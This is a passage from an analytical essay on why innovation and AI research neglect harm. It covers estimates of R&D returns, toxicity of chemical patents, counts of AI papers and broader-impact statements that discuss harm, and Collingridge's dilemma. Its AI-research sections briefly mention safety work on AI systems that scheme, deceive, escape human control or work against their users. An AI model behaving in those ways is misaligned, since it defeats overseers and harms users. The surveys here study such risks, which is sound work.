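Demand may itself reflect bias among funders. An official who is convinced that innovation is good will pay for research on how to get more of it, and a scholar with no opinion will apply for the money. Only one of the top two explanations in the survey by Sveiby and colleagues is about what researchers believe. The difference matters to anyone who wants more research on harm, because criticizing scholars for their bias is pointless if they would willingly study harm for a suitable grant.

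Demand for research on harm seems to best explain when it appears, though the evidence is thin. The difficulty of studying consequences helps explain why so many researchers stopped at adoption. The evidence for bias is strongest for well-meaning people's confidence that their own work will do no harm, which is a narrower bias than critics usually have in mind.

Funders could test the importance of money directly by following up applicants who narrowly missed a grant to study the harm done by an innovation. If those applicants studied the harm anyway, lack of money is not the main obstacle, but if most of them went back to studying adoption, it probably is.

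## Estimates of innovation's total benefits and harms

A defender of innovation research could argue that researchers are right to neglect harm. If innovation does far more good than harm, working out how to get more of it may be the most useful thing they can study. Economists' estimates of the total benefits are very large. Estimates of harm are patchier and usually cover only one kind of damage.

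### The return on a dollar of research

In 1900, 18% of American boys died before their first birthday. At 2005 death rates, it would take until age 62 for 18% of males to die. Average income in the United States is about 25 times what it was in 1820. In *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, Jones and Summers (2022) cite these changes and credit innovation with a central part in them. They then estimate the social return to research and development (R&D), which is what everyone gains per dollar spent on it, including people who had no part in the invention.

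Economists have often studied this question one innovation at a time. In 1958 Zvi Griliches estimated that each dollar spent on developing hybrid corn, the seed that Ryan and Gross studied in Iowa, brought at least $7 in benefits. But hybrid corn was a success, and economists rarely study failures, so a collection of such cases could make research look more profitable than it is. Jones and Summers avoid this problem by studying the whole US economy, because total R&D spending includes the projects that failed.

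They imagine that the country stops all R&D for one year and then resumes the same projects. The country saves a year's spending on R&D, about 2.7% of national income. But income per person, which normally grows by 1.8% a year, does not grow that year. Every later improvement also arrives a year late, so people are about 1.8% poorer in every future year than they would have been.

To compare a single saving with a permanent loss, Jones and Summers discount the future at 5% a year, which means that $1.05 next year counts the same as $1 today. For each $100 of national income, the pause saves $2.70 once and costs $1.80 a year forever. A permanent income of $1.80 a year is worth $1.80 ÷ 0.05 = $36 today. The benefit of each dollar of R&D is therefore

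(1.8% ÷ 5%) ÷ 2.7% = 13.3 dollars.

This baseline assumes that R&D causes all the growth in income per person and that the benefits arrive immediately. Jones and Summers acknowledge that both assumptions overstate the benefits and that other assumptions understate them. The table shows how the estimate changes when they alter one assumption at a time.

| Change to the baseline | Benefit per $1 |
|---|---|
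| None | $13.30 |
| Discount the future at 10% instead of 5% | $6.70 |
| Benefits take 20 years to arrive | $4.90 |
| Add the cost of all the extra capital per worker | $4.00 |
| Official figures overstate inflation by 1.1 points a year | $21.50 |
| Count the value of longer lives, on cautious assumptions | $15.80 |

The cost of capital makes the most difference. A better microchip is no use until somebody builds machines with it, so the cost of the machines arguably belongs in the calculation. Including it raises the annual cost from 2.7% of national income to 9% and lowers the return to $4.

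Jones and Summers conclude that it is difficult to find an average return below $4, even on very conservative assumptions. However, they also consider the possibility that half of all growth comes from sources that need no investment, such as workers getting better at their jobs. Combined with the full cost of capital, this would halve the return to $2, which would still make innovation a good investment.

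All these figures are averages for past research. An extra dollar may achieve less, for example because new projects duplicate existing ones. Jones and Summers estimate that an extra dollar returns between $3.70 and $11.40, depending mainly on how much earlier discoveries help or hinder later ones.

### Harms missing from GDP

Jones and Summers measure benefits by growth in GDP, the total value of what a country produces. This measure already subtracts some harms, including the business that competitors lose. *¿Has Schumpeterian Creative Destruction become more destructive?* gives the example of a new product worth $10 a year that makes $4 of Kodak's output obsolete. If Kodak's workers and machines then stand idle, GDP rises by only $6.

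The other negative effects that Jones and Summers list are duplicated research and the possibility that today's discoveries make later ones harder to find. They do not list pollution or illness, and GDP is a poor measure of both. If a factory's new process poisons a river and people downstream need hospital treatment, statisticians add both the factory's output and the treatment to GDP.

The adjustment for longer lives deals with part of this problem. Life expectancy is a net figure, since deaths from cigarettes, car crashes and dirty air all reduce it. It still rose from 47.3 years in 1900 to 78.5 in 2018, so it is hard to argue that innovation has shortened American lives overall. But life expectancy does not reflect illness that makes people miserable without killing them, or damage that has not happened yet, such as future warming from fuel already burned.

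To bring the $4 return down to $1, where society only breaks even, the missing harms would have to cancel three quarters of the benefits. One such harm is the damage to Americans' health from hormone-disrupting chemicals, including some in plastics, flame retardants and pesticides. A 2016 estimate, cited in *Rethinking Directed Technical Change* (Biggi, Giuliani and colleagues, 2025), puts the cost at 2.33% of GDP. That is nearly as much as the country spends on R&D. But these chemicals are the product of decades of innovation, and ordinary growth adds the same amount to income in about sixteen months. Some of the damage, such as lost work, lowers GDP and so is already included in Jones and Summers's figures.

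On this evidence, innovation has benefited Americans much more than it has harmed them. Its net effect on the whole world is harder to judge. Jones and Summers argue that other countries also benefit from American innovations, which would raise the return, but pollution also crosses borders.

### Correction, delay and Hirschman's warning

Correcting an innovation's harms can take decades after people notice them, which complicates the optimistic argument that harms get corrected while benefits last. Rachel Carson publicised the dangers of the pesticide DDT in *Silent Spring* in 1962, and the United States banned it ten years later. The Stockholm Convention, a treaty that restricts DDT and other long-lasting poisons worldwide, took effect only in 2004, 42 years after the book. Chemicals of this kind also stay in the environment and in people's bodies long after a ban.

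The possibility of correcting harm is also a poor reason for researchers to ignore it, because somebody has to discover the harm before anyone can correct it. Jones and Summers mention research on the dangers of smoking as one source of longer lives, so some of the return they credit to innovation comes from studying the harm done by a product.

Delay is a stronger objection. If a new vaccine would save 10,000 lives a year, an extra year of testing means 10,000 more deaths unless the tests reveal a serious problem. Jones and Summers's imaginary pause gives the cost of delay in lost income, and a similar calculation is possible for life expectancy. American life expectancy rose by 31.2 years between 1900 and 2018, or about three months per year. If innovation caused all of that gain, stopping it for one year would have shortened each person's life by roughly three months. The mistake of innovating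 too little could be called "irresponsible stagnation", a phrase from the title of a UCL lecture, *Responsible innovation and irresponsible stagnation*.

However, this is an argument against slow approval, and research on harm need not delay an innovation. A scholar can study how a new office system affects employees while they are using it. Delay matters only when people hold an innovation back until the research is finished. The right amount of caution then depends on the innovation, because a year's delay does far more harm for a vaccine in an epidemic than for a new flavour of crisps.

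In *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991), the economist Albert Hirschman examined two centuries of arguments against reforms such as universal suffrage and the welfare state. Opponents kept claiming that a reform would make the problem worse, that it would achieve nothing, or that it would endanger something valuable. Hirschman called the first claim the perversity thesis. He accepted that reforms sometimes backfire, but thought that opponents claimed this far more often than the facts justified.

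Someone who dislikes a new technology can use the same arguments without knowing anything about it. "There will be unintended consequences" is true of almost every change, so it can't be a reason to oppose one in particular. But Hirschman's warning has little force against a critic who names a harm, explains how it happens and measures it. Pelto did this when he showed that Skolt families were slaughtering reindeer to pay for snowmobiles.

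### Lists of decline and gains for the few

Optimists list indicators that show steady human progress. In their editorial on the dark side of innovation, Coad and colleagues respond with a list of indicators that show steady deterioration, which they blame largely on innovation. They cite works on subjects such as disappearing wildlife, plastic in the oceans, childhood obesity and falling sperm counts. They also set out several dimensions of harmful innovation and distinguish between types of harm.

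The second list is a useful corrective because it includes things that GDP and life expectancy miss. But the two lists can't show whether the world is better or worse off overall, because plastic in the ocean and infant survival have no common measure. Innovation may also not be the only cause of the changes on either list. Cheap processed food may have made more children fat, for example, but population growth and rising incomes matter too. Cheap food also prevents hunger, so the same technology can belong on both lists. Off-grid solar power is another example. Optimists would surely count it as progress, but the book version of the special issue that Coad and colleagues introduce has a chapter on the electronic waste it creates.

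Luc Soete, an economist at Maastricht University, accepts that technical progress has raised total income throughout history, but criticizes scholars for assuming that every innovation does so. In *From Emerging to Submerging Economies*, Soete (2013) compares their attitude to an old Guinness advertisement and sums it up as "Innovation is Good for You". The economist Joseph Schumpeter's phrase "creative destruction" describes new products and firms that replace old ones and leave society richer. Soete reverses it to "destructive creation", meaning innovation that benefits a few people at the expense of many and reduces welfare in the long run. His examples in *Is innovation always good?* include financial products that bring quick profits to a few and larger costs to society later.

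One way this can happen is that a company makes its own older products less useful. Soete cites a 2010 mathematical model by Emilio Calvano in which doing so always raises the company's profits. In an invented example, a woman owns a phone that would give her another £200 worth of use. A new model would be worth £430 to her, but she keeps the old phone because the new one costs £400 and is worth only £230 more to her. Then the manufacturer stops supporting the old phone and it becomes useless. She buys the new one and is left with a gain of £30, when she would have had £200. The phone costs £250 to make, so the company earns £150. She has lost £170, so together they are £20 worse off. Statisticians count the £400 sale as output and do not subtract the lost value of the old phone.

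Soete also worries about services that depend on a network, and writes that in such industries it has become "expensive to be poor". For example, a parcel company that delivers only in city centres can undercut a postal service that uses its city profits to pay for rural deliveries. This makes the service cheaper for city customers but may make it worse for villagers.

His definition combines two claims, but one can be true without the other. An innovation can hurt more people than it helps and still raise total income, or lower total income while giving most people a small benefit. The parcel company may do the first, which would be unfair but not wasteful. Soete also calls destructive creation widespread but gives no figure for how common it is, so he shows only that Jones and Summers's average could hide many harmful innovations.

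Soete offers an explanation for why economists know so little about this. Governments in the United States and Europe set up offices in the 1960s and 1970s to assess the effects of new technology, but that work developed outside economics, and no equivalent emerged for innovation. He quotes the economic historian Paul David, who asked why economists debate whether firms spend too much on research but rarely discuss whether innovation can be too fast.

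### Measuring the toxicity of new chemicals

Chemistry is one of the few fields in which researchers have tried to measure harm across thousands of inventions. In *Patent Toxicity*, Biggi, Giuliani and Martinelli (2020) extract every chemical compound from the section of a patent that defines what the inventor owns. They then run 22 computer models that predict from each compound's structure whether it is likely to cause any of ten kinds of damage. Five of these affect people, such as cancer and liver damage, and five affect the environment, such as poisoning bees. Finally, they add up the results for each patent.

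They tried the method on ten patents, each for a chemical that regulators already considered hazardous. The models flagged between 37.5% and 100% of the compounds in each patent as toxic to people. In a patent for a glyphosate-based weedkiller, they flagged 221 of 224, so the danger came from other compounds as well as the main ingredient.

These percentages are probably too high, because a compound counts as toxic to people if any one of seventeen models classifies it as toxic. If each model wrongly flagged 5% of harmless compounds and their errors were independent, the method would flag 58% of harmless compounds. The real error is likely to be smaller, since several models test for the same thing. The harm a toxic compound does also depends on how much of it reaches people. As Biggi and colleagues point out, many inventions never become products, and the models can't predict how compounds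 interact. A later version by Biggi, Giuliani and colleagues (2022) compares the ten hazardous chemicals with other groups of chemical patents, which gives the scores a baseline.

Biggi and colleagues (2025) use a stricter version of the method to examine what happened after the Stockholm Convention restricted twelve long-lasting pollutants. Chemists call a replacement "regrettable" if it turns out to be as bad as the original. For example, manufacturers replaced bisphenol A, a chemical used in food cans, with bisphenol S, which proved similarly toxic to embryos.

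The researchers identified 283 possible substitutes for the banned pollutants and found 21,305 inventions that used them. They classed an invention as regrettable only if it contained a compound that was both long-lasting and highly toxic, and they used only predictions that the software rated as highly reliable. About 19% of the inventions were regrettable and 55% were safer. The rest, which the researchers call "purgatory patents", fell in between.

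They then compared the growth in regrettable patents after 2004 with the growth in a control group of safer patents from unrelated areas of technology. Regrettable patents increased by an extra 2.74 a year on average, a rise of 150% over the pre-2004 average of 1.83. The increase was 401% for substitutes for the pesticide dieldrin but only 12% for dioxins, which are mostly accidental by-products and so need no substitutes. Biggi and colleagues suggest that chemists prefer to work with familiar kinds of molecules, and that companies followed the treaty's wording but ignored its purpose.

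This is a perversity thesis of the kind Hirschman warned about, since it implies that a ban on poisons led to more poisons. The study provides some evidence for that claim but doesn't establish it. To keep the control group separate, the study excluded safer patents in the areas where regrettable ones were common. Those are the patents most likely to compete with the regrettable ones, so the comparison can't show whether the treaty encouraged safer substitutes even more. The study also counts patents, not how much of each chemical people used. Its results are mixed as well, since regrettable substitutes for DDT became less common in the United States after the national ban in 1972.

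European evidence suggests the opposite. *Steering responsible innovation* (Biggi, 2024) studied how REACH, the European Union's main law on chemicals, affected patents filed at the European Patent Office from 1990 to 2016. When regulators listed substances as being of very high concern, the toxicity of the patented chemicals fell significantly. One possible reason for the difference is that European regulators also screen new chemicals for likely toxicity, which makes it harder to replace one toxic chemical with another. If so, lawmakers can learn how to write better bans by studying the harm done by substitutes, which is more useful than concluding that bans don't work.

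### Why an average can't settle what to study

The average return on innovation can be high even if many innovations are harmful. Suppose a country develops a hundred innovations for £1 million each.

| Kind of innovation | Number | Benefit of each | Harm of each | Net gain from the group, after costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great success | 5 | £100m | 0 | £495m |
| Modest success | 50 | £2m | 0 | £50m |
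| Failure | 35 | 0 | 0 | −£35m |
| Harmful | 10 | £3m | £13m | −£110m |
| **All** | **100** | | | **£400m** |

The country spends £100 million and gets back £500 million net of harm, so each pound returns £5, a little more than Jones and Summers's most cautious figure. Yet ten of the hundred innovations do more harm than good, and five produce almost all the profit.

Suppose that in a second country the ten harmful innovations are harmless failures instead, and each great success brings £80 million rather than £100 million. The average return is still £5. A researcher who found out how to prevent the harm could save people in the first country a great deal of money and suffering, but in the second there would be no harm to prevent. Somebody who knew only the average could not tell the two countries apart.

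The value of studying harm depends on how well researchers can detect it and how much their mistakes cost, so records of false alarms matter as much as records of harm. Suppose researchers in the first country examine all hundred innovations just before launch, at £400,000 each, and stop five of the harmful ones. The studies cost £40 million and prevent a net loss of £50 million, so the country gains £10 million. If the researchers also stop one great success by mistake, the country loses £100 million in benefits and would have been better off without the studies.

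Researchers could improve the odds by learning where harm usually occurs, which requires studying the harm that earlier innovations did, even if their average benefit was large. If this narrowed the search to twenty innovations that included the same five harmful ones, the studies would cost £8 million and the country would gain £42 million.

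## Counts of what AI research says about harm

Researchers can learn where harm usually occurs only by looking for it. Several groups have counted how often AI researchers do this, in far larger bodies of work than the 32 management articles that Segercrantz and colleagues read. The comparison with innovation studies is inexact, because scholars in that field observe other people's inventions, while most AI researchers build the systems they write about. AI researchers who ignore harm are therefore usually ignoring what their own systems might do.

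### Influential papers before 2020

For *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2021), Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues coded 100 highly cited papers in machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data. The papers came from the 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019 meetings of NeurIPS and ICML, the field's most prestigious long-running conferences. Six researchers read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion, noted every quality the paper presented as desirable, and rated how far it considered possible harm.

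The rating had four levels: no mention of harm, a mention, a discussion, and a discussion that deepened readers' understanding. Ninety-eight papers did not mention harm, one mentioned it, one discussed it, and none reached the top level. Some of the 98 presented ways to identify people in images, swap faces or generate video, although other researchers had already studied how people misuse such tools.

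Authors mostly stressed technical qualities. They praised performance in 96% of papers, generalisation (a method also working on other data or tasks) in 89%, and efficiency in 84%. They mentioned no social need in 68% of papers, and rigorously explained how the work would meet one in only 4%. As with the 32 management articles, this looks more like a narrow interest in technical or commercial success than a belief that innovation is always good for society.

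The 98% figure somewhat overstates the neglect. One of the papers presents a faster way of "projecting a vector onto the ℓ1-ball", a geometrical calculation that does no obvious harm. It would be unreasonable to expect a discussion of harm in that paper, though not in one on face-swapping. Birhane and colleagues also deliberately chose famous papers, because these shape what other researchers value. Their result therefore describes the work that the field admires, which may differ from its average paper.

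### What researchers wrote when a conference asked

In 2020 NeurIPS began to require every paper to include a statement of broader impact, covering both good and bad consequences for society. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected all 1,898 statements. About 10% effectively declined to answer, which the conference allowed for very theoretical work. This share was 25% for papers on theory and 2% for papers on applications. The average statement was 169 words long. The longest, 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on the language model GPT-3. Some of that paper's authors had worked mainly on questions such as misuse and fairness.

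Ashurst and colleagues estimated how many statements dealt with harm by searching for synonyms of "negative". They found them in 80% of statements, and synonyms of "positive" in 90%. The search is a crude proxy, as they acknowledge, since a researcher can warn about fake videos without using any such word, or use one while discussing something else.

Even so, the gap between this result and the 2% of earlier papers that mentioned harm is large. The samples and methods differ, but probably not by enough to explain it. Most researchers found something to write about harm once a conference asked them to, which suggests that they had been silent in large part because few people asked.

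AI researchers' broader impact statements often had little substance. In *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) read a random sample of 300 statements and sorted the effects described in them by theme.

| Theme | Share of 300 statements |
|---|---|
| Efficiency | 30% |
| Bias and fairness | 24% |
| Robustness and reliability | 21.3% |
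| Privacy | 19.3% |
| Environment | 10% |
| Work and jobs | 6.3% |
| Media, including misinformation | 6% |

These figures combine good and bad effects, so "environment" includes both researchers who expected a method to save electricity and researchers who worried about its carbon footprint. Nanayakkara and colleagues did not count how many statements discussed harm. They found that 64% of statements identified who might be affected, though sometimes only by naming a field such as health care. About 10% indicated when an effect might occur, but rarely in more detail than whether it would be immediate.

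A few researchers named specific harms. One team, whose algorithm could plan thousands of health interventions at once, warned that it might encourage clinics to replace community health workers with automated calls. Other researchers listed benefits and added a sentence at the end about possible military use. Another team wrote that "no one is put at disadvantage from this research".

The researchers had little reason to write better statements. The organisers had promised not to reject a paper solely because of its statement, and researchers usually wrote the statement when the research was finished, too late to change the project. Ashurst and colleagues cite a survey of 50 researchers, most of whom had spent less than two hours on the statement. Reviewers could separately flag a paper on ethical grounds. According to *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*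 (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021), 13 papers went to ethics advisers. The conference rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the researchers revise the statement or remove problematic data.

Lack of expertise was probably a problem too. Prunkl and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which a British funder asked nanoscience researchers to list the risks of their proposed projects, including risks to society. None of the researchers mentioned future effects on society, and most listed minor risks such as laboratory safety. Those who considered larger effects had brought in specialists from other disciplines.

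NeurIPS replaced the separate statement with a checklist in 2021, after authors asked for more guidance and flexibility. The checklist included a question about whether they had discussed any potential negative effects on society. The discussion could go anywhere in the paper, but it counted towards the page limit. The conference allowed an extra page for this and other new requirements, though researchers could fill it with technical results.

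A later version of the checklist asks researchers to discuss good and bad effects and to point out any direct path from their work to a harmful use. It also notes that many papers are too basic to have a particular application. In *Iteration Head* (2024), a study of how language models reason step by step, the researchers justified their answer by saying the work was "focused on enhancing our understanding of machine learning systems". This shows how little a researcher has to write, though the answer may be reasonable for such a paper. The change also made discussions of harm harder to count, since they no longer have their own section.

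### How much research on harm there is now

In the newest count, *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 accepted conference papers from 2020 to 2025. Seven of the ten conferences deal with machine learning, language processing or AI in general, and three with ethics and society.

Silva and Oduro count papers in two fields. AI ethics covers harms to people and groups, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. AI safety covers work on understanding and controlling highly capable systems so that they do not pursue the wrong goals, escape human control or help somebody build a weapon. Safety grew from 34 papers in 2020 (0.5% of the total) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). Ethics stayed between 5% and 7%, and safety overtook it in 2025.

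The share of AI papers that count as safety research depends heavily on the definition of safety. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) examined 9,439 papers on generative AI that five companies and six American universities published between January 2020 and March 2025. They used a broader category of safety and reliability, which includes privacy and bias. It covered 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'.

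Either way, the share of AI papers that mention harm is well above the 1 in 1,000 that the Hanken group reported. In Silva and Oduro's data, 3,532 safety and ethics abstracts mention harm to people. That is 5.1% of all the papers, about fifty times the Hanken group's figure. The true share could be higher, because papers outside those two fields may also mention harm.

This comparison makes AI research look somewhat better than it should, because it includes three conferences devoted to ethics and society. A count of innovation research would also look better if it included toxicology journals. But 97% of the safety papers and 66% of the ethics papers appeared at the seven mainstream conferences, where the people who build models publish their own work. In 2025, safety and ethics papers together made up more than a tenth of the papers at those seven conferences. Innovation studies has had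 nothing comparable for most of its history.

It is less clear that AI research as a whole has become more concerned with society. Markus, Gilardi and Stetsenko (2025), in *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary*, analysed 101,919 papers posted on the public repository arXiv between 2014 and 2024. They trained a program on about 1,000 hand-labelled sentences to recognise ethical values and social concerns. It classed the main research question as societal in 12% of papers, and societal content rose and fell over the decade without a clear trend. Safety research could grow quickly without changing the societal share much, since it still made up only 4% of the 2024 conference papers that Silva and Oduro studied.

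"Societal" includes useful applications, and medical imaging was one of the most frequent topics, so the 12% doesn't measure research on harm. The program's mistakes may also inflate the figure. It classified 94% of its test sentences correctly, and if it misclassified societal and other sentences at the same 6% rate, a true share of 7% would show up as 12%.

### Which harms researchers study

Safety and ethics researchers look at different harms and use different evidence. These are Silva and Oduro's figures for the two fields.

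| Share of papers | Safety | Ethics |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract mentions harm to people or social groups | 11.3% | 77.8% |
| Uses automated measurements | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Includes a study of people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Uses evidence from systems in use | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Includes an audit | 0.4% | 4.9% |

The figures in the first row depend partly on Silva and Oduro's definitions. They did not count an abstract that mentioned only catastrophic risk or "harmful content" in general. A safety researcher who works on preventing an AI system from escaping human control could fairly object that such an escape might harm everyone. Silva and Oduro also defined ethics as research on harm to people, so a high figure for that field was almost guaranteed.

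The study's other results are harder for safety researchers to dismiss. The abstracts of 37% of safety papers described no harm. Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers were mainly about biological risk, scheming and deception by AI systems, tests for dangerous capabilities, or ways to control a system that may be working against its users. Almost three quarters were about interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), attacking models to find weaknesses, or training them to behave as intended. This work may well reduce catastrophic risks, and companies and research groups publish some studies of those risks outside conferences. Still, few peer-reviewed safety papers directly study the disasters that people most often say the field exists to prevent.

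Ethics research is uneven too. Privacy accounts for 949 of its 4,226 papers, and fairness in decisions such as who gets a loan or a job accounts for 883. Only 58 are mainly about workers, including the people who label training data, and 33 are mainly about effects on the environment and society at large. Computer scientists probably work more on privacy and fairness because they can often express these problems mathematically and test solutions on standard datasets. Doing the same for a whole occupation's loss of work is much harder.

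Strauss and colleagues found that 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers covered any area where AI products could do serious damage in everyday use, such as medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and copyright. After adjusting for how many of the authors worked at each institution, they counted six company papers and 16 university papers on behavioural problems such as flattery and persuasion. None dealt with addiction to chatbots or the relationships people form with them.

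These figures are shares of all the generative AI papers, and they count papers on a topic whether or not those papers study harm. Strauss and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for keywords, so a paper on using a language model to predict share prices would count if its abstract contained the word "financial". They classified only 18% of the finance papers and 26% of the medical ones as safety or reliability research. The search could also miss relevant work, since the medical keywords included "hospital" and "clinician" but not "patient". The figures are therefore a poor estimate of how much harm researchers investigate, though the absence of any papers on chatbot relationships is still informative.

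A researcher can mention a harm without gathering evidence about it, for example by writing that face recognition could help the police spy on people. Investigating that harm would mean finding out which police forces use the system, how often it misidentifies people, and what happens to them next. In Silva and Oduro's data, 5.1% of all papers mention harm to people, while about 220 safety and ethics papers, or 0.3% of the total, used evidence from systems in use.

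The 0.3% leaves out useful laboratory tests. Such a test can show, before any company buys a hiring program, that it marks down women, and finding a fault before release is better than counting the people it harmed afterwards. But in a laboratory, researchers can test only for problems that somebody has already thought of.

### Who does the research and who reads it

Computer scientists increasingly study social questions without help from other disciplines. Markus and colleagues found that teams made up only of computer scientists and engineers wrote 49% of the societal sentences in 2014 and 71% in 2024. The share from teams that included social scientists or humanities scholars, but no natural scientists, fell from 26% to 4%.

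Those mixed teams asked a societal question in 35% of their papers, compared with 8% for computer scientists alone. A team that has already decided to study hate speech has a good reason to recruit a sociologist, so this difference doesn't prove that adding one makes a team think about society. But if the nanoscience experiment is a guide, teams without such specialists may focus on the harms they already know how to measure.

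Companies have also become more involved. In the papers that Birhane and colleagues coded, the share with at least one corporate author rose from 24% in 2008–09 to 55% in 2018–19. Strauss and colleagues found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had more citations for safety and reliability research than any of the six universities. The companies concentrated on testing models and training them to behave as intended, while universities did most of the research on bias.

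The separation of discourses that the Hanken group described partly exists in AI research, but there it is between two groups that both study harm. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) sorted 6,442 papers using 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords. Only 9.5% of the papers contained terms from both lists, even though a single term from the other list was enough to count.

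A gap like this could do damage. Safety researchers develop filters that stop language models from producing abuse. Silva and Oduro found several papers showing that filters and similar measures work badly for some racial minorities, especially speakers of African American English. The researchers who found this presented it as an ethics problem. Of the 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race and none named Black communities. An engineer who reads only safety papers might never learn that the filter has this fault. But some of the findings appeared at mainstream language conferences, where the engineer could easily have come across them.

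None of these studies measured whether the people who build models read research on harm. That question matters little for much of safety research, because the builders' own colleagues write it. For harm to users, a bigger obstacle may be that outsiders have little evidence to offer the builders. Strauss and colleagues point out that the companies hold the records of what people ask their systems and how the systems respond, and that publishing evidence of harm could expose them to lawsuits. Independent researchers rely on press reports, incident databases and a few collections of chat logs. Strauss and colleagues propose giving researchers access to the companies' records, which is in line with their work for a project that campaigns for more disclosure. But a university researcher who wants to know how often chatbots give dangerous medical advice in practice can't find out by reading more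 papers, while the company may already have the answer in its logs.

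## Attempts to foresee consequences and tests of how well they work

A company can detect harm in its logs only after people have started using its product. By then customers rely on the product and other firms have built on it, so changing it costs far more than it would have earlier. Governments, funders and researchers have spent more than half a century looking for ways to find harms sooner, but it is unclear whether any of these methods work.

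### Collingridge's dilemma

Collingridge (1980), in *The social control of technology*, described a "dilemma of control". While a technology is new, people can still change it easily, but they know too little about its harms to justify changing it. Once the harms are plain, control has become "costly and slow".

*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, gives one reason why people know little about a technology's effects early on. A young technology keeps changing, and many of its effects appear only once people use it widely and build it into their work and habits. The Sevettijärvi district had only two snowmobiles in the winter of 1962–63, so no study then could have measured what seventy would do to the reindeer there.

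Collingridge therefore asked how to keep mistakes cheap to correct, rather than how to predict better. He told decision makers to consider a technology's "control cost", the cost of correcting a mistaken decision. He argued that a society should keep several technologies available so that it does not depend on one, and should keep monitoring a technology long after adopting it. He distrusted projects that take years to build, come in large units, tie up a lot of capital and need special infrastructure. His examples included nuclear power stations, large irrigation schemes and the space shuttle. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that scholars often cite the dilemma but rarely engage with this advice.

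Flexibility usually costs something. Suppose a region expects to need 1,000 megawatts of extra power. It can build one large station for £1 billion, or ten small ones, one after another, for £120 million each. If the forecast is right, the small stations cost £200 million more. If the region turns out to need only half as much power, it can stop after five small stations, which cost £600 million, and save £400 million compared with the large one. On average, the small stations cost less if the chance of such an error is more than one in three.

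The region might never discover its error, though. Collingridge described a "hedging circle" in which energy planners, afraid of shortages, assume high growth in demand and build enough power stations to meet it. Consumers respond to the plentiful supply by using more, so the forecast comes true. A later check against the figures would find it accurate, even though the region might have managed well with less power.

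Collingridge's advice also works less well when harm builds up from many small decisions. A snowmobile is small and cheap and needs no special infrastructure, so it passes most of his tests. Any Skolt family could have sold its snowmobile, but that would not have restored the reindeer herds. Long-lasting chemicals pose a similar problem because they remain after a ban. Following his advice still requires predicting which effects people will be able to reverse.

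Collingridge also worried about experts who dominate a field. In the 1930s the leading authority on lead in the environment was Kehoe, whose findings led to a mistaken threshold for safe exposure. Collingridge wanted decision makers to expect disagreement among experts and let them argue for rival positions. Genus and Stirling point out that he did not explain how to decide who counts as affected by a technology, or how those people could gain influence over it.

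### Technology assessment and responsible innovation

The US Congress had more faith in foresight, and in 1972 it created the Office of Technology Assessment to advise it on the likely effects of new technology. The chair of a congressional committee requested a study, and a board of six senators and six representatives, half from each party, decided whether to approve it. The staff then recruited an advisory panel with a range of interests and expertise, commissioned work from outside specialists and sent drafts to reviewers. The final report described what the technology might do, who might gain or lose, and what Congress could do about it, but did not recommend a policy.

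The panels and reviewers at the Office of Technology Assessment made it harder for one expert to dominate. But critics complained that the office's studies took too long to be useful in fast-moving debates. Congress stopped funding the office in 1995.

The format also makes the office's record hard to assess. If a report sets out the likely effects of four policies and Congress adopts only one, the other three forecasts cannot be tested. Readers can still check whether the report missed an important effect.

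Responsible innovation moves some of this work from government advisers to the people who fund and carry out research. In the founding article of 2013, Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten gave it four dimensions. The company whose navigation app sent drivers down Mill Lane could have applied them as follows:

- Anticipation means exploring what an innovation might do, including effects that nobody intends. The company could have asked what would happen if every driver received the same short cut.
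- Inclusion means listening to people outside the project. A resident could have mentioned the parked cars.
- Reflexivity means examining one's own purposes and assumptions, such as the assumption that only drivers' time matters.
- Responsiveness means changing course as a result, for example by limiting how many cars the app sends down a residential street.

Stilgoe and his co-authors had tried the approach on a British project in geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate. The researchers wanted to pump water up a hose held up by a balloon, as a first test of equipment that might one day spray particles into the stratosphere to cool the planet. The funders had an independent panel review the plan and delayed the test so that the team could consult more people. The team cancelled it in 2012, partly because of concerns about a patent application. The case shows that such a review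 can influence a real project, but not that the review prevented harm, because the test would only have sprayed water and nobody knows whether it would have led to anything larger.

Genus and Stirling fear that responsible innovation can become a way of deciding how to implement a technology that powerful interests have already chosen. The European Union made responsible innovation a theme of its Horizon 2020 research programme, but Genus and Stirling write that EU policies still tend to treat innovation of any kind as good. They also note that organisers often invite the public to comment while others make the important commitments elsewhere.

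### Speculation and prediction

In 2007 the philosopher Alfred Nordmann criticised a habit in writing about the ethics of nanotechnology. A writer starts by saying, for example, that if brain implants ever let people read each other's thoughts, society will need new privacy rules. Later the writer drops the "if" and treats the missing rules as an urgent problem. Nordmann objected that this treats a remote possibility as a fact and takes attention away from technologies already in use.

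Dropping the "if" from a forecast is a bigger mistake when more things have to happen first. If the implants would require four independent advances, each with a 50% chance of success, the chance of all four is 1 in 16, or about 6%. A writer who treats the four advances as certain overstates that chance sixteenfold.

However, a small chance of a very large harm can still deserve attention. If thought-reading implants would do £10 billion worth of damage, a 1 in 16 chance of them means an average loss of £625 million, which is more than a certain loss of £100 million. This defence of speculation works only if the chance can be estimated believably. For a technology that does not exist, the estimate may be little better than a guess.

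Supporters of responsible innovation reply that anticipation is different from prediction. Genus and Stirling describe its purpose as exploring possibilities. Nordmann himself held a similar view by 2014, when he favoured searching for alternative scenarios and technical options over trying to gain complete knowledge of the future. For example, a city can plan for the closure of its main bridge without predicting whether a flood, a strike or a collision will close it.

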